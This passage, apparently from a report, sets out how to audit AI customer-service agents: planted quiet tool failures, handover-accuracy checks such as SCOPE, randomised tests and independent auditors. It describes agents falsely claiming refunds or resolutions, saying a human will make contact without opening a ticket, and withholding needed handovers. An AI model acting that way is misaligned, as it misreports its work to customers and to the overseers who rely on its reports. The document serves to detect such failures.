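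| Quiet tool failure | The refund tool reports success but creates no refund | Reads the payment record and doesn't claim a refund | The tool works |
| Indirect request for a person | "Is there somebody who could look at this with me?" | Offers her a person | "Does somebody need to be home for the delivery?" |

Quiet failures take the most care to plant. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the tool call succeeds and the records stay correct, but the tool returns a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) includes a tool reply marked "ok" with gibberish where an account balance should be. A test of false refunds also needs the reverse, where the tool's reply looks correct but the records haven't changed.

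The auditor has to check that the agent encountered the fault, because an agent that never called the faulty tool hasn't passed the test. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two faults that affected a particular tool took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials.

What the agent could have found out also matters. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent saw information that contradicted the fault. If the payment record would have shown that the refund was missing and the agent didn't check it, the agent should fail. If the payment record was also wrong, the shop's systems are responsible.

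*AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for this kind of testing, sensibly bases its main verdict on fixed checks and uses an AI judge's opinion as a diagnostic aid. It injects only one fault at a time, so an auditor should add some combinations, such as two requests with a silent failure on the second. Each case also needs many runs with different wording. An agent that passes all 20 runs of a case could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%.

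Someone other than the detector's builder should write the test cases. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught every planted silent failure in runs with two models (32 of 32 and 21 of 21). But the planted faults withheld exactly the tools the detector's rules looked for, and the paper warns that the result doesn't extend to silent failures in general.

Planted cases can expose failures, but they don't measure how often those failures happen. The Canadian auditors placed 167 test calls, and only 17% of the answers to general questions about individual taxes were accurate. In recordings of real calls, 50% of answers to the same type of question were accurate. The Canada Revenue Agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) that the 17% came from 50 calls, and that general enquiries make up only about 20% of its traffic. That is a fair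 objection to using 17% as an overall rate, but even the 50% accuracy in real calls is very poor.

### Audit handovers in both directions

An audit needs a sample of closed conversations, to find customers the agent should have handed over, and a sample of handovers, to find customers who didn't need a person. The handover rate alone can be very misleading. Suppose 200 of 1,000 customers need a person, and the agent hands over 150 of them plus 30 who don't. Its handover rate of 18% is close to the ideal 20%, but it has made 80 mistakes, 50 by failing to hand customers over and 30 by doing so needlessly.

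*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) offers a useful way to find both kinds of mistake. It turns a written policy into narrow questions for an inexpensive language model and combines the answers with ordinary code. For handovers, the model answers two questions: whether the conversation warranted a handover, and whether the agent's last reply made one. The code marks the agent correct if the two answers match.

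The test set had 286 customer-service dialogues, divided almost equally between the four possibilities:

| | Agent handed over | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Handover warranted | 74, correct | 69, withheld |
| Handover not warranted | 70, needless | 73, correct |

The table shows how often SCOPE and two alternatives judged the agent's decision correctly. One alternative gives the model the whole policy in one prompt. The other, AFlow, automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls.

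| Model | Whole policy in one prompt | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

SCOPE did much better than a single prompt, but AFlow beat it with two of the three models. AFlow had an advantage because it could ask the model to reason between steps. Two stronger models that received the whole policy and reasoned about it scored 89% (GPT-5.5) and 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The results support asking separate questions, but they don't show that SCOPE is the only way to do it.

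The accuracy figures combine withheld and needless handovers, so an auditor would have to measure each separately. Real conversations will probably contain fewer mistakes than this test set, where nearly half the decisions were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 real decisions are wrong and the checker is 95% accurate on both good and bad ones, it will catch about 48 mistakes but also flag about 48 good decisions, so a person needs to read what it flags.

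The test's rule is also too narrow for a shop. Under this rule, a handover is warranted only when the customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times without moving it forward, so a customer who asks once for a person wouldn't qualify. In one example, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never came. This doesn't meet the rule because the second message adds that the carrier has marked the parcel as delivered and signed for. Many auditors would want a person to handle that case. A shop should keep the two questions but use its own handover rules to decide when a handover is warranted.

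"Handed over" needs a stricter test too. Mazza and Levi accept a reply that says a human will make contact, but the agent can write that without opening a ticket. The auditor should check the queue to see whether the request arrived and whether an employee answered it.

### Test a change before adopting it

When a company changes its completion metric or how it pays its vendor, comparing the months before and after is weak evidence of whether the change made customers better off, because other things change too. The US Social Security Administration's phone service improved in the year the agency both expanded automation and moved about 1,000 employees a day onto the phones, so its totals can't show how much each change contributed.

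Random assignment solves this problem. To test a new training reward or handover rule, a shop would:

1. Prepare two versions of the agent that differ only in that respect.
2. Assign each customer at random to one version, and keep her there if she comes back.
3. Decide in advance what counts as a met request and how long to wait for it.
4. Check the outcome for everyone assigned, including those who left early or reached a person.

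Tests should mainly measure whether the customer got what she needed from anyone, not whether the agent got credit for a resolution. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the resolution rate rose while the share of customers who got help fell from 88% to 84%, so anyone comparing the two versions by resolution rate would have picked the worse one.

The shop would need to check about 1,200 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that four-point drop. Detecting a one-point drop would take about 17,000 in each group, which is feasible only if the shop can determine most of the outcomes with database queries.

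Pricing is harder to test because a price changes how the vendor behaves, not just how one conversation goes. The vendor would have to assign client companies at random to the old or new price, or switch them to the new price in a random order. If the vendor trains one shared model on every company's results, the new incentive will affect both groups, and the test will understate its effect. The number of companies also limits the test's precision, however many conversations each one has.

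### Publish a few figures together

A company can improve any single rate at the expense of another, so it should publish a few figures side by side:

| Measure | Out of |
|---|---|
| Customers whose requests were all met, by anyone | All customers who made a request |
| False successes | All conversations |
| Handovers withheld | Conversations that warranted one |
| Needless handovers | All handovers |
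| Customers who reached a person, and their typical wait | Customers who asked for one |
| Recontacts about the same problem, across all channels | All closed conversations |
| Outcomes the audit couldn't determine | All conversations in the sample |

Each figure should come with its sample size, its margin of error and a breakdown by type of problem. The 12% in the sample of 400 could consist of 18 false resolutions among 300 delivery questions (6%) and 30 among 100 refunds (30%). The overall rate would then understate the risk for customers waiting for refunds.

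Breakdowns by customer group matter for the same reason. In Canada, callers from the northern territories had a priority line and reached the tax agency promptly, while others waited half an hour on average. Where it is lawful and safe, a shop might compare customers by language, channel, or screen reader use. Small groups need their own, larger samples. If 6 of 50 conversations in Spanish were false resolutions, the rate would again be 12%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 21%.

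### Who should do the audit

Zendesk both awards the "verified" label and bills for it, so it has a financial interest in a lenient check, even if nobody there acts on that interest.

There is still a good case for vendor checks. A vendor can check every conversation soon after it ends, while an outside auditor might read a few hundred a month. The vendor also knows its own logs and can apply the same test to all its clients. It has a reason to keep its label reliable, since it could lose clients who find it unreliable.

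The buyer also has a conflict of interest, since it saves on wages when customers give up quietly. Buyers may also not check the vendor's figures. The Canadian auditors found that neither the tax agency nor the department that managed its phone contract could confirm that the activity on the vendor's invoices was accurate. Both had relied on the vendor's figures.

The vendor should keep checking every conversation, and the shop should compare completion claims with its own records. An outside auditor should set the definitions, draw the random sample, write the planted cases and contact the customers. The contract needs to give that auditor access to the full logs, including abandoned conversations, and require the vendor to announce any change to how it counts resolutions. The auditor's fee and reappointment shouldn't depend on the result. A full audit may cost too much for a small shop,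 but an employee who doesn't manage the agent could spot-check fifty random resolutions a month.
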